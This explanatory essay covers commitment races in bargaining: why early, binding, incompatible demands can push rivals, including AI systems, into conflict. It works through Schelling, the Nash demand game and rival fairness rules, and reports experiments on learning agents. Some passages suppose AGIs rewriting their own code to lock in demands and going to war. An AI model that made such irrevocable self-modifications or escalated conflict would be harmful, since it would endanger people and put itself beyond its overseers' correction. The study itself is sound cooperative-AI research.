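# How early, incompatible demands over shared resources can lock rivals into war

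## The argument and the terms it uses

Two parties want the same resource, and each irrevocably commits to taking at least 60% of it before learning what the other has done. The claims add up to 120%, so no division satisfies both. Bargaining fails, and each party may then walk away from the resource or fight over it. If either had asked for 40%, they would have reached a deal, and the party with 40% might well have preferred it to a war.

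The figures come from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan of work for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. In his version, two AIs can each build a successor that will demand 60% whatever happens. If one does this, the other can verify it only after a delay, during which both may build such successors.

The accident is much older than the AI version. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer absolutely binding. If each side knows the worst terms the other would accept, the first to make such an offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it, and taking it is better than no deal. Schelling then had the parties bargain by letter. A letter binds its writer when signed, but the other side learns of it only when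 it arrives, so two letters can cross in the post. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who has sworn to pay at most $16,000. The seller would have accepted $16,000 rather than not sell, but has sworn to take no less than $19,000. The sale fails, although any price in between would have been better for both than no sale.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He meant systems that can modify themselves, and so may be able to make an oath just by changing some code.

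### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument concerns agents that Kokotajlo calls consequentialists. They choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, which for his purposes means that they give no weight to history. If somebody has maliciously arranged an agent's options so that only bad ones remain, the agent still picks the best of them.

If such an agent faces a rival that has already bound itself to demanding 60%, it can have 40% or no deal. It takes the 40% if that is better than no deal, even if the rival bound itself solely to get this result. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards for that reason. He also calls them bullies, because they will happily press a rival whenever they expect it to give in and not retaliate.

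Together, these two traits reward committing first. An agent that yields to commitments it has learned of lets whoever made them set the terms, and a bully will want to be the one who made them. In ordinary life, reputation limits this advantage. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect the same demand tomorrow, so even a pure consequentialist may refuse. But the stakes in a single encounter can be high enough to outweigh this concern, and Kokotajlo adds that repeated dealings do not always remove the first mover's advantage. He points to the folk theorem, a family of results in game theory showing that repeated play can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones.

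"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn things and make their choices, not to clock time. An agent that binds itself on Monday does not influence one that binds itself on Tuesday without having heard about it, since nobody gives way to a commitment they don't know about.

The disaster comes from each agent committing without knowing about the other's commitment. Neither then has a reason to give way, and by the time they find out, they no longer can. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AGIs each resolve early on to punish bullies, but with slightly different ideas of which requests are fair. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

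All the agents would do better if they all learned more before binding themselves, and Kokotajlo grants that each has some motive to wait and think. But each also gains by committing before the others do, when it knows less. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players pass a growing pot back and forth. Both profit if the passing continues, but each is tempted to stop and take the larger share now. He answers the objection that no advanced AI would be so stupid by arguing that the pressure to commit acts early, on agents that may not yet be wise in the ways that matter.

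Another objection is that people seldom carry out brutal threats or fight costly fights, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, and could more easily convince others of its commitment. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against. Reputation would restrain them less if they didn't expect to live among many powerful peers who would exploit any sign of weakness, which may be the case. And people do sometimes fight such fights, especially when there is no authority over them. These replies are good reasons to doubt that human experience carries over to AI, but they aren't evidence of how any AI would behave, and the 2019 essay contains no formal model or data.

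Kokotajlo heads the essay with the warning "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", and he ends it by writing that he is not certain the problem is a big one. He says he is not claiming that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, only that the stakes justify much more thought than people had given the matter. In two later notes, he wrote that the argument had so far stood the test of time and, in September 2020, that he considered it one of the most important things to be thinking about. Someone can hold that last view while thinking the disaster unlikely.

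The argument depends most on the premise of cowardice, that agents give way to this sort of pressure. If an agent is known never to give way, its rivals gain nothing by committing first and have no reason to race. But the agent has to decide to refuse before the demand arrives, so its refusal is also a commitment, of exactly the kind that led the two AGIs in the example to war.

A race to commit can end badly in two ways, and Kokotajlo's examples mix them. In the first, one agent threatens to hurt another unless it gives in, the other has committed to not giving in, and the first carries out the threat, harming both. The second requires no threat. Each party has claimed a share for itself, and the bargain fails because the shares add up to more than is available. The discussion below focuses on these incompatible demands and covers threats mainly for comparison.

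### Demands, commitments and what happens without a deal

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay, uses "bargaining" to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from lawsuits and diplomacy to deciding who gets how much computing power. In its model, two agents, Alice and Bob, each report a demand and what they will do if bargaining fails. If their demands are compatible, they split the resource accordingly. If they lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% for Alice and 70% for Bob, bargaining fails and each does what it said it would do.

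A *demand* is the smallest share of the contested resource that a party says it will accept. Demands are *incompatible* when they add up to more than the whole resource. Making a demand does not by itself commit a party to it. For example, a buyer who says he will pay no more than $16,000 may well offer $17,000 ten minutes later.

A *commitment* is a step that removes one's own freedom to act otherwise later, or attaches a penalty to doing so. Schelling describes a buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for a house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he will not pay it. Commitments can also be much less direct. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an agent makes a commitment by changing its own values or the rule by which it makes decisions.

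A commitment is *credible* when the other side has good reason to believe that the party making it will keep it. Credibility therefore depends on the audience. A buyer's bet may convince a seller who has seen the contract but not one who has not, and in the second case the buyer has given up his flexibility without gaining any influence. Schelling calls this a needless surrender. The crossed letters are worse, because both parties have given up their flexibility and, until the letters arrive, both believe they have gained something by it.

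A party's *outside option* is what it does if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or fighting for it. The value of this option determines the smallest share the party would accept. If a fight would leave each side, after all the damage, as well off as having 20% of the resource, then each side prefers any share above 20% to fighting, and both prefer any split between 20/80 and 80/20 to war. The *bargaining range* is the set of splits that both sides prefer to a failure to agree.

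A wide bargaining range is the source of the trouble. A *bargaining problem* is a situation in which everyone prefers any of several agreements to no agreement, but the parties rank those agreements differently. Two friends who want to meet and don't care where can also miss each other, but they don't have a bargaining problem because they don't disagree about which café would be best. Schelling saw that nothing within the range holds the parties at any particular point. Wherever they stand, at least one of them would have been willing to concede more, and the other knows it. Commitment is attractive because the other side has no reason to wait for concessions from a party that cannot make them.

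*Lock-in* is the state in which a party can no longer withdraw a demand, even if it wants to. At its extreme, a commitment leads to lock-in, but a party that faces only a modest penalty can still back down. The opening case depends on lock-in, because a party that was merely stubborn about its 60% could have come down to 40% on learning of the other's claim.

### The Nash demand game and Chicken

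The mathematician John Nash gave the simplest version of the problem. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, proposed two ways to solve a bargaining situation. One was to list the properties a solution should have and show that only one outcome has them all. The other was to model the negotiation as a game in which each player decides alone, which led to what game theorists now call the Nash demand game. The economists Rong and Roy trace this game to a 1953 paper, in which the players first announce what each will get if they disagree and then make their demands.

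In the simplest form of the game, two players claim shares of a pie of size 1. Player 1 claims *x* and player 2 claims *y*, each without seeing the other's claim.

- If *x* + *y* ≤ 1, player 1 receives *x* and player 2 receives *y*.
- If *x* + *y* > 1, they receive the disagreement payoffs *d*₁ and *d*₂, whatever they claimed.

The rules lock players in to their claims, because there is no second round. They also keep each player ignorant of the other's claim, since "simultaneous" means only that neither player could adjust its claim to the other's. Letters that cross in the mail are simultaneous in this sense, and so are commitments two AIs make before either can verify the other's.

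The standard way to analyse such a game is to look for its Nash equilibria, the pairs of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. If both disagreement payoffs are 0.2, as in the example of the fight, every pair of claims that adds up to exactly 1 and gives each player at least 0.2 is an equilibrium. When the claims are 0.6 and 0.4, a player who asks for more causes disagreement and gets only 0.2, and one who asks for less gets less. The same is true of 0.5 and 0.5, and of 0.3 and 0.7, and nothing in the rules favours one of these pairs over another.

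The claims 0.6 and 0.6 are not an equilibrium. Each player gets 0.2, but given the other's claim, it would have got 0.4 by asking for 0.4. Player 1 was playing its part in the 0.6/0.4 split, and player 2 was playing its part in the 0.4/0.6 split. Each made a reasonable choice based on the mistaken expectation that the other would claim 0.4.

Kokotajlo illustrates his argument with a different game, Chicken, and most people who meet the subject think of Chicken first. Two drivers head for each other. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other has just done the same. The two games are close relatives. Allow only the claims 0.4 and 0.6 in the demand game, share any leftover pie equally, and the result is a game of Chicken in which claiming 0.4 amounts to swerving:

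| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Player 2 claims 0.4 | Player 2 claims 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims 0.4** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| **Player 1 claims 0.6** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 |

In Chicken, the drivers clash only over who yields, so a convention such as letting the car already on the bridge go first is enough to prevent a crash. In a demand game, the parties must also agree on how much to yield. Both may be willing to yield and still yield too little. If each plans to claim 0.7 but then commits to 0.55, both have made a concession, but their demands are still incompatible and each gets 0.2. A failed demand game, unlike a crash in Chicken, therefore doesn't show that either side refused to make any concession.

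In the demand game, both sides lose as much when their demands slightly exceed the total as when they greatly exceed it, which need not be true of real disputes. A commenter on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* questioned this all-or-nothing rule and sketched a softer one. Each side commits to 51%, and each commits to destroy only whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus a little more in proportion to its own shortfall. The commenter estimated that both would then end up with 47%, so a small overlap in their demands would destroy 6% of the pie without causing a war.

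## Why each side gambles on a high demand

The bargainers in Schelling's example know that their binding letters can cross in the post. Before signing, each has to ask how likely it is that the other has already signed, or will sign before this letter arrives. Someone who signs anyway knowingly accepts a risk of stalemate in return for a chance of winning outright.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60%. They are in the same position, except that the delay comes from verification instead of the mail. During that delay, each AI can only estimate whether its rival has acted.

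Schelling noticed that being hard to reach can be an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment cannot deter a bargainer who never receives it. If the other side knows this, it also knows that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate. A buyer who mails his commitment and then leaves for a month in the mountains therefore improves his position, provided the seller knows he has gone. But the seller may do the same, and then neither receives the news that would have deterred him from committing himself.

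### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals contest a resource of size 1. Each either waits or commits to taking a share *d*, which is more than half. If both wait, they split the resource evenly. If only one commits, it gets *d* and the other gets 1 − *d*. If both commit, they fight, and each gets an outcome worth *w*, which is no more than the 1 − *d* it would have gotten by waiting.

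Suppose one side thinks that the other will commit with probability *p*. Its expected payoffs are:

- from committing: (1 − *p*)*d* + *pw*
- from waiting: (1 − *p*)/2 + *p*(1 − *d*)

These are equal when

*p* = (*d* − 1/2) / (1/2 − *w*).

Committing is the better choice if the rival's probability of committing is below *p*, and waiting is better if it is above *p*. When both sides commit with probability *p*, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, so this is an equilibrium. If they choose independently, the chance of war is *p*².

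| Demand *d* | Value of war *w* | Chance that each side commits | Chance of war | Average payoff for each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 20% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 80% | 64% | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 33% | 11% | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 83% | 69% | 0.29 |

The risk of war rises steeply with *d* because larger demands give each side more to gain and less to lose by committing. In the rows where war is worth nothing, a side that commits to a demand of 60% gains 0.1 if the rival waits. If the rival also commits, it loses 0.4, because it could have had 40% by yielding. Committing is a good bet only if the rival is more than four times as likely to wait as to commit. At a demand of 90%, a side can gain 0.4 and lose only 0.1, since yielding would leave it just 10%, so it has little reason to be cautious.

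A milder war has a similar effect. With a demand of 75%, raising *w* from 0 to 0.2 makes a clash less painful, so both sides risk it more often and the chance of war rises from 25% to 69%. In this example, the increase is large enough to leave both sides worse off on average.

The same game has two other equilibria, in which one side always commits, the other always waits, and war never occurs. But each side would rather be the one that commits, and if nothing distinguishes them, neither has a reason to expect the other to wait. The equilibrium shown in the table doesn't require either side to choose at random, because the probability *p* can describe how unsure each side is about what the other will do. If both sides underestimate the other's chance of committing, war can be much more likely than the table suggests. For example, if each rival thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other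 will commit to demanding 60%, both will commit and war is certain.

### Many compatible pairs

The worked example fixes the size of the demand, but in the Nash demand game the players choose their own. Their demands may still be incompatible, because every pair of claims that exactly uses up the pie is an equilibrium, provided neither player would do better with no deal.

An equilibrium is a pair of claims, but each player chooses only one of them. If disagreement is worth 0.2 to each player, every claim between 0.2 and 0.8 is the best reply to some claim by the rival. A player who has worked out all the equilibria therefore still doesn't know which of these claims will fit the rival's.

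Some clashes are equilibria too. If both players claim 0.9, each could reach a deal only by cutting its own claim to 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 it gets from disagreement, so neither wants to change. A very large demand therefore gives the other side no reason to moderate its own. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) makes a related point with a model in which players are penalized for backing down. In that model, a demand that leaves the opponent little to gain by conceding makes the opponent's commitment firmer.

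Theorists have tried to single out one pair of demands from the list. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, lets players back down at a cost, then raises that cost until retreat is practically impossible, which leaves only one possible division. In the simplest form of the model, a player whose cost of backing down rises twice as fast as the other's gets two-thirds of the pie. Nash in 1953 and Carlsson in 1991 used other methods and reached different answers. Because the answers differ, a player who relies on one theory has to hope that the rival is relying on the same one.

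### When moderate demands drop out

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) studied two players dividing a surplus. Each player either stays flexible or pays a small cost *c* to try to commit to a share of its choosing. If only one succeeds, it gets its demand and the other takes what is left. If neither is committed, they divide the surplus in some default way, assumed here to be an even split. If both succeed and their demands are incompatible, the surplus is lost.

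Ellingsen and Miettinen discarded every choice that does worse than some alternative no matter what the rival does. They then repeated this with the choices that remained, a procedure game theorists call iterated strict dominance. If commitment attempts never fail, three outcomes survive. One player gets everything in two of them, and the third has a high probability of conflict.

*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) explains why any player who commits to a demand will ask for more than half. Paying to commit to half or less gains a player nothing. A flexible player already gets half from a flexible rival. From a committed rival, it gets whatever the rival's demand leaves, which is at least as much as any compatible demand would have secured.

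Suppose players care only about the size of their share, and one is considering a commitment to 60%. That player could instead use a lottery, committing to demand everything with probability 60% and staying flexible with probability 40%. Against a flexible rival, the 60% demand yields 0.6. The lottery yields an average of 0.8, with 0.6 coming from the chance of taking everything and 0.2 from the chance of an even split. Against a committed rival, who by now must be demanding more than half, the 60% demand always leads to conflict. The lottery leads to conflict only when the player commits. Making a commitment also lowers the player's payoff, and the lottery reduces that average loss because the player commits less often. The 60% demand is therefore worse against either kind of rival. The same argument rules out every other demand for less than the whole pie.

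Moderation doesn't make a player safer here, because once every committed player asks for more than half, a demand of 51% clashes with a committed rival's demand just as surely as a demand of 100% does. It also gains less when the rival is flexible. The two AIs that each demand 60% are therefore not an example of Ellingsen and Miettinen's result, because players in their model who could choose any demand would not settle on 60%. Something else would have to explain the figure, such as a shared idea of how much one can get away with.

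Each player is left with two options, claiming everything or staying flexible. This is the worked example with *d* = 1 and *w* = 0, except that committing now lowers a player's payoff by *c*. If the rival commits with probability *p*, committing yields 1 − *p* − *c* and staying flexible yields (1 − *p*)/2, and these are equal when *p* = 1 − 2*c*. If *c* is 1% of the pie, each player commits 98% of the time, they clash about 96% of the time, and each gets 1% of the pie on average.

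Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, note that even a small cost of commitment can make an impasse considerably more likely. If commitment is free and both players bind themselves to demanding exactly half, neither gains by changing its choice. If commitment has a small cost, each would rather stay flexible, because the other's demand for half would produce the same even split without that cost. But once a player is flexible, its rival can claim everything, so the even split is no longer stable.

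In an earlier working paper, *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) concluded from this that the only workable alternative to costly conflict is a very unequal relationship of authority, in which one party gets all the surplus. The players cannot reach an efficient compromise, even though nothing prevents them from paying each other.

### When a commitment may fail

Unreliable commitments can make the gamble more attractive. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, each attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*. If *q* is less than 1, the only outcome that survives their elimination procedure is that both players try to claim everything and end up in conflict with probability *q*².

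To see why, suppose a player is certain that the rival will try to claim everything. If the rival's attempt succeeds, the player gets nothing whether it tries to commit or not. Its own choice matters only when the rival's attempt fails, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. In that case, staying flexible yields half the pie. Trying to commit yields the whole pie if the attempt succeeds and half if it fails, an average improvement of *q*/2. Before costs, the player therefore gains

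*q*(1 − *q*)/2

by joining in. If the rival stays flexible, the gain from trying to commit is *q*/2, which is larger. So if the cost is below *q*(1 − *q*)/2, the player should try to commit whatever it expects the rival to do.

If attempts succeed half the time, a player gains 12.5% of the pie by joining in, and the chance of conflict is 25%. Each player can expect 37.5% of the pie before costs, compared with 50% if both had stayed flexible. If attempts succeed 90% of the time, a player gains only 4.5% of the pie by joining in, the chance of conflict is 81%, and each can expect 9.5% of the pie before costs.

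As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player's best choice leaves both worse off. In the worked example, a player who was sure that the rival would commit did best to wait. Here the player no longer has that reason to wait, because yielding to a rival who claims everything brings nothing, and the rival may turn out not to be bound.

### How much depends on the assumptions

This result depends heavily on players claiming everything. Suppose instead that a player knows the rival will try to bind itself to 60%, and that the player can either attempt the same or stay flexible. Yielding now brings 40%. If conflict is worth nothing, attempting the same is better only if attempts succeed less than 20% of the time, the same threshold as in the worked example. Restraint makes sense again once the rival's demand leaves something worth having. But Ellingsen and Miettinen's players can choose their own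 demands, and they choose ones that leave the rival nothing.

A player who expects a rival to claim everything will do the same only if commitment costs little enough, and the threshold depends on the chance of success. If attempts succeed 99% of the time, the cost must be less than about half a percent of the pie. Above that level, a player should yield to a rival that is sure to try but should still try if the rival is likely to stay flexible, so each is again gambling on what the other will do. For example, suppose attempts succeed 90% of the time and cost 10% of the pie, and the players choose between claiming everything and staying flexible. In the balanced equilibrium, each tries about 86% of the time, and the chance of conflict is about 60%, down from 81% when the cost is low enough that both always try.

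The players also have to move without seeing each other's choice. If one commits first and the other sees it in time, the second gives way, and the outcome is very unequal but peaceful. Work by Li, cited in Dutta's 2012 thesis, suggests that the waste may also depend on whether players choose their demand and try to commit to it in one step or two.

Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, kept simultaneous commitments but made them expire after each round, and fixed in advance who would make each offer. In their model, the players agree at once. The proposer has no use for a commitment and offers the other player whatever share that player has committed to, as long as the remainder is better than waiting for another round. Knowing this, the other player commits to the largest share the proposer will still offer. Miettinen and Perea add that waste would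 return if the players expected their commitments to last into later rounds.

The incentive to make a high demand also depends on whether the parties can choose to back down. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, commitments hold or fail by chance, and an extreme demand is as likely to hold as a modest one. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, instead let the parties choose whether to back down and accept a penalty, and found that higher demands often backfire because they make it harder for the opponent to concede.

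The two AIs could avoid conflict by making each 60% demand lapse when its owner discovers a clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda explains in a footnote why an AI might refuse to make its demand revocable. A rival that can see the demand will be dropped can exploit this by demanding a lot. If the rival is bound to its own demand, the AI gains no more from a revocable demand than from waiting. A rival that expects no resistance also risks nothing by committing.

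Repeated dealings can bring moderate demands back. In Pei's model, two players divide a new pie in every period, and each division they reach becomes the default for the next one. If they are patient and lose little by committing to a demand, there are equilibria in which each commits to half in almost every period and occasionally stays flexible or claims everything. A player who stays flexible to avoid the loss from committing therefore runs a small risk that the rival will take the whole pie, which would become the default for later bargains. A player who claims everything will usually clash with a rival's demand for half and get nothing in that period.

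Pei shows that such equilibria exist, but not that players will reach them. If the default changes for reasons outside the players' control, they commit only to demanding the whole pie, as in the one-off game. The argument also requires a long series of bargains, because a precedent is of little use to a party that may not survive the first war.

Miettinen and Vanberg studied groups whose members can try to commit before each round to rejecting anything below a chosen share. When everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay gets worse as the group grows. If a deal needs the consent of all but one member, the waste disappears, because members who demand too much risk being left out of the winning coalition. Two rivals cannot restrain each other in this way, since neither can make a deal without the other.

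The players in all these models calculate without error. Experiments such as the one in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) test how real people behave.

### When the other side cannot see the claim clearly

So far, we have assumed that a party that learns of a demand also learns its exact size. Real claims are often vaguer. One state can watch another build on a contested island without knowing whether the installation is civilian or military. Wolitzky (2022) showed in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* that this kind of uncertainty can cause conflict even when only one side makes a claim and both know each other's preferences.

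In his basic model, a claimant takes a share *x* of a pie of size 1. The claimant can also overreach, taking so much that the other side would rather fight than accept. The other side sees only a noisy signal of *x* and either accepts or rejects the claim. If it rejects, both get nothing.

The responder cannot accept every claim. If it did, the claimant would keep raising *x* past the point where accepting makes sense. In every equilibrium where the responder sometimes accepts, the claimant always demands exactly the whole pie, which leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and rejecting. In the most peaceful of these equilibria, the responder accepts when the signal is below a cutoff and rejects when it is above. Because the signal is noisy, it sometimes exceeds the cutoff even though the claimant has made the expected demand, and the two sides then fight.

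Both sides would be better off if the claimant took slightly less and the responder knew it. But the responder can't see such a small concession. The concession makes a high signal only slightly less likely, and the claimant values the reduced risk of conflict less than the share it would give up. Announcing the concession doesn't help, because a claimant who had taken everything would say the same thing.

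The cutoff has to be strict enough to stop the claimant from asking for more. If *A*(*x*) is the chance that the responder accepts a claim of *x*, the claimant chooses *x* to maximise *x* · *A*(*x*). For *x* = 1 to be the best choice, the extra gain from a slightly larger claim must offset the extra risk of rejection. This requires *A*(1) + *A*′(1) = 0, where *A*′ is the rate at which acceptance changes as the claim grows. If the errors in the signal follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pie, this condition gives a chance of conflict of about 4.5%. If the standard deviation is half the pie, the chance is about 30%. The risk disappears as the signal becomes perfectly accurate.

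Wolitzky also studied a version in which the two sides take turns making claims. In the equilibria he focuses on, a player does better when the rival sees the player's claims more clearly and when the player sees the rival's claims less clearly. He connects this with Schelling's remark about the bargainer who cannot receive messages. Each side therefore has reason to make its own demands clear and largely ignore the other's.

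When the two sides face each other repeatedly and both can see the signal, the responder can deter excessive claims by treating a certain level as a trigger for fighting, provided the signal is accurate enough. When only the responder sees it, Wolitzky finds that for a broad class of strategies the responder cannot keep the claimant from demanding everything. The risk of conflict in any one period can still be very small if both sides are patient. But if a single rejection starts a permanent conflict, those small risks accumulate, and the probability that the two sides are fighting approaches 1 over time.

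## Why capable reasoners may still fail to match their demands

Players in the formal models of commitment clash because each tries to get as much as it can. In the main example of Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem*, two AGIs clash although each wants only to resist bullies, because they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution as the threshold.

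### Two rules for a fair division

Both solutions are rules for choosing one division from the bargaining range. A party's *gain* is how much better off a division leaves it than no deal would. Nash's rule picks the division that makes the product of the two gains largest. A party's best possible gain is the most it could gain from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than no deal would. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gains, and makes that fraction as large as the resource allows.

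Suppose A and B contest a resource of size 1, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A values every part of the resource equally. B does too until it has half, but has no use for more.

| A's share | B's share | Product of gains | A's gain, as a fraction of its best | B's gain, as a fraction of its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 33% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 50% | 100% |
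| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 67% | 67% |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 75% | 50% |

Nash's rule gives A half, because the product of the two gains peaks there at 1/4. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives A two-thirds, because it gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. If A's share is *x*, A gains *x* out of a possible 1, and B gains 1 − *x* out of a possible 1/2. These fractions are equal when *x* = 2(1 − *x*), so *x* = 2/3.

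If A insists on 2/3 of a resource and B insists on 1/2, their claims add up to 7/6. Each claim is fair by the claimant's own rule. But A thinks B is due only 1/3, and B thinks A is due only 1/2, so each thinks the other is asking for 1/6 too much. If both have committed to punishing bullies, each will punish the other.

If the parties swapped rules, A would ask for 1/2 and B for 1/3, leaving a sixth of the resource unclaimed. A mismatch is therefore dangerous only when each party uses the rule that favours it. That would happen in half of all mismatches if chance alone decided who used which rule, and more often if parties lean towards rules that suit them.

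Neither rule rests on a mistake that a cleverer agent would spot. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that only their solution meets a set of four requirements for settling a bargain. Nash had derived his solution from a slightly different list. Both lists require that the parties waste nothing, that swapping the parties' positions swaps their shares, and that the units used to measure each party's gains make no difference.

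The lists differ on whether options that nobody chooses should affect the outcome. Suppose B at first wanted as much as it could get, so that both rules gave an even split, and then discovered that it had no use for more than half. Nash required that removing unchosen options leave the choice unchanged, so his rule still gives an even split. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule now gives A more, because an even split would give B everything it could want and A only half of what it could want.

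Nash's requirement also has an awkward consequence. Suppose two players can reach payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.75, 0.75), or mix these by lottery. Nash's rule selects (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) is then added, Nash's rule selects that instead, and the second player's payoff falls to 0.7. This happens even though the new option never reduces the most the second player could get for any given payoff to the first. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule avoids this loss and gives both players about 0.77. Someone who finds the loss unacceptable has a reason to prefer that rule, while someone who thinks unchosen options should not matter has a reason to prefer Nash's. The proofs show which rule follows from which requirements, but not which requirements to accept.

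### Normative disagreement

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of clash in systems that learn. The paper defines normative disagreement as a difference over the principle for choosing among outcomes that would benefit everyone. For instance, two companies might each train a system to negotiate for them and deploy it without first agreeing on a standard of fairness.

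The simplest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two people each choose a concert, and both get nothing if they choose different ones. In the symmetric version, they get payoffs of 3 and 2 if both choose Bach, and 2 and 3 if both choose Stravinsky. They prefer different concerts, but they can toss a coin. Every impartial rule, meaning one that ignores which player is which, selects the coin toss.

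In the asymmetric version, Bach is worth 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, and Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. A rule that maximises the total selects Bach, and a rule that maximises the worse-off player's payoff selects Stravinsky. A coin toss gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises their product, as Nash's rule requires. Impartiality can therefore leave several defensible answers, in this case three, though it does rule out some outcomes. For example, given a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule favours the second.

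Parties that agree on a rule may still make incompatible demands if they measure gains differently. In the case of A and B, suppose the rule is to make the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. If a unit of the resource counts the same for both, A gets half. If B's gains are scaled so that having all it wants counts as 1, A gets two-thirds. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule give the same division on either scale, but other rules require the parties to agree on how to compare their gains.

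Stastny and colleagues trained agents using two learning methods designed to produce cooperation, then compared how the agents did with the partners they had trained with and with partners trained separately. In the first method, an agent takes account of how its behaviour will affect what its opponent learns. The second is a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates in whatever way scores best on a chosen measure of welfare and punishes a partner that it judges to be cheating.

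In two games with one obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents usually cooperated with strangers too. In two asymmetric bargaining games, they did somewhat worse with strangers that used the same definition of welfare, and much worse with strangers that used a different one. Although the first learning method contains no explicit standard of fairness, separate training runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate.

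One of the bargaining games closely resembled Kokotajlo's example. Two agents moved around a grid and collected coins. Some coins could be collected only if both agents stepped on them together. Collecting these produced the highest total payoff but benefited one agent more than the other. Someone who cares about equality would sometimes let the disadvantaged agent take a coin of its own. The tit-for-tat agents treated some of these moves as cheating and punished them, even though the partner was following an impartial standard.

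Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a set of standards to choose from. An agent that found its partner following a different standard would switch to another standard in its own set instead of punishing. In the repeated version of the concert game, coordination now failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. But flexible agents were easy to exploit. An agent that accepted either of two standards ended up following whichever one a less flexible partner insisted on.

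These were small games in which the agents knew each other's payoffs exactly and had no way to discuss their differences. The experiments show that separate training can produce incompatible ideas of fairness, but not how often more capable systems would fail to reconcile them. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to deliberate together about which principles to use.

### Refusing some of the time

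Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety, argued in reply to Kokotajlo that agents get into commitment races only if they respond foolishly to a committed rival. He gave the example of the ultimatum game, in which two players must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing. Suppose he thinks $5 is fair and a rival demands $6. Always accepting would reward the demand, while always refusing would leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky would instead accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the rival gets slightly less on average than the $5 it could have had by asking for a fair split. Committing earlier doesn't help the rival, because the chance of acceptance depends only on the size of the demand.

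The same calculation works for any demand. If a rival demands *d*, its fair share is *f*, and conflict is worth *w* to it, then the demand does not pay as long as the probability of acceptance is below

(*f* − *w*) / (*d* − *w*).

Suppose conflict is worth nothing and A demands 2/3. If B considers 1/2 a fair share for A, B gives in slightly less than three-quarters of the time, so the risk of conflict is just over 1/4. If B instead demands 1/2 and A considers 1/3 a fair share for B, A gives in slightly less than two-thirds of the time, and the risk is just over 1/3. When conflict is milder for the side making the demand, the other side has to refuse more often. If war were worth 0.2 to A, for example, B would have to refuse A's demand about 36% of the time.

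This improves on rigid demands, which would make conflict certain in the case of A and B. It also makes conflict over small differences unlikely. A demand for 51% from someone whose fair share is 50% leads to conflict only about 2% of the time. Nobody gains by exaggerating what they are due.

But A honestly believes that two-thirds is fair, and a policy that makes unfair demands unprofitable won't necessarily change A's mind about what is unfair. If A holds to its demand, on average it gets 1/2 of the resource, B gets 1/4, and the remaining quarter is lost. A one-in-four risk of war between two powerful AI systems is still very serious.

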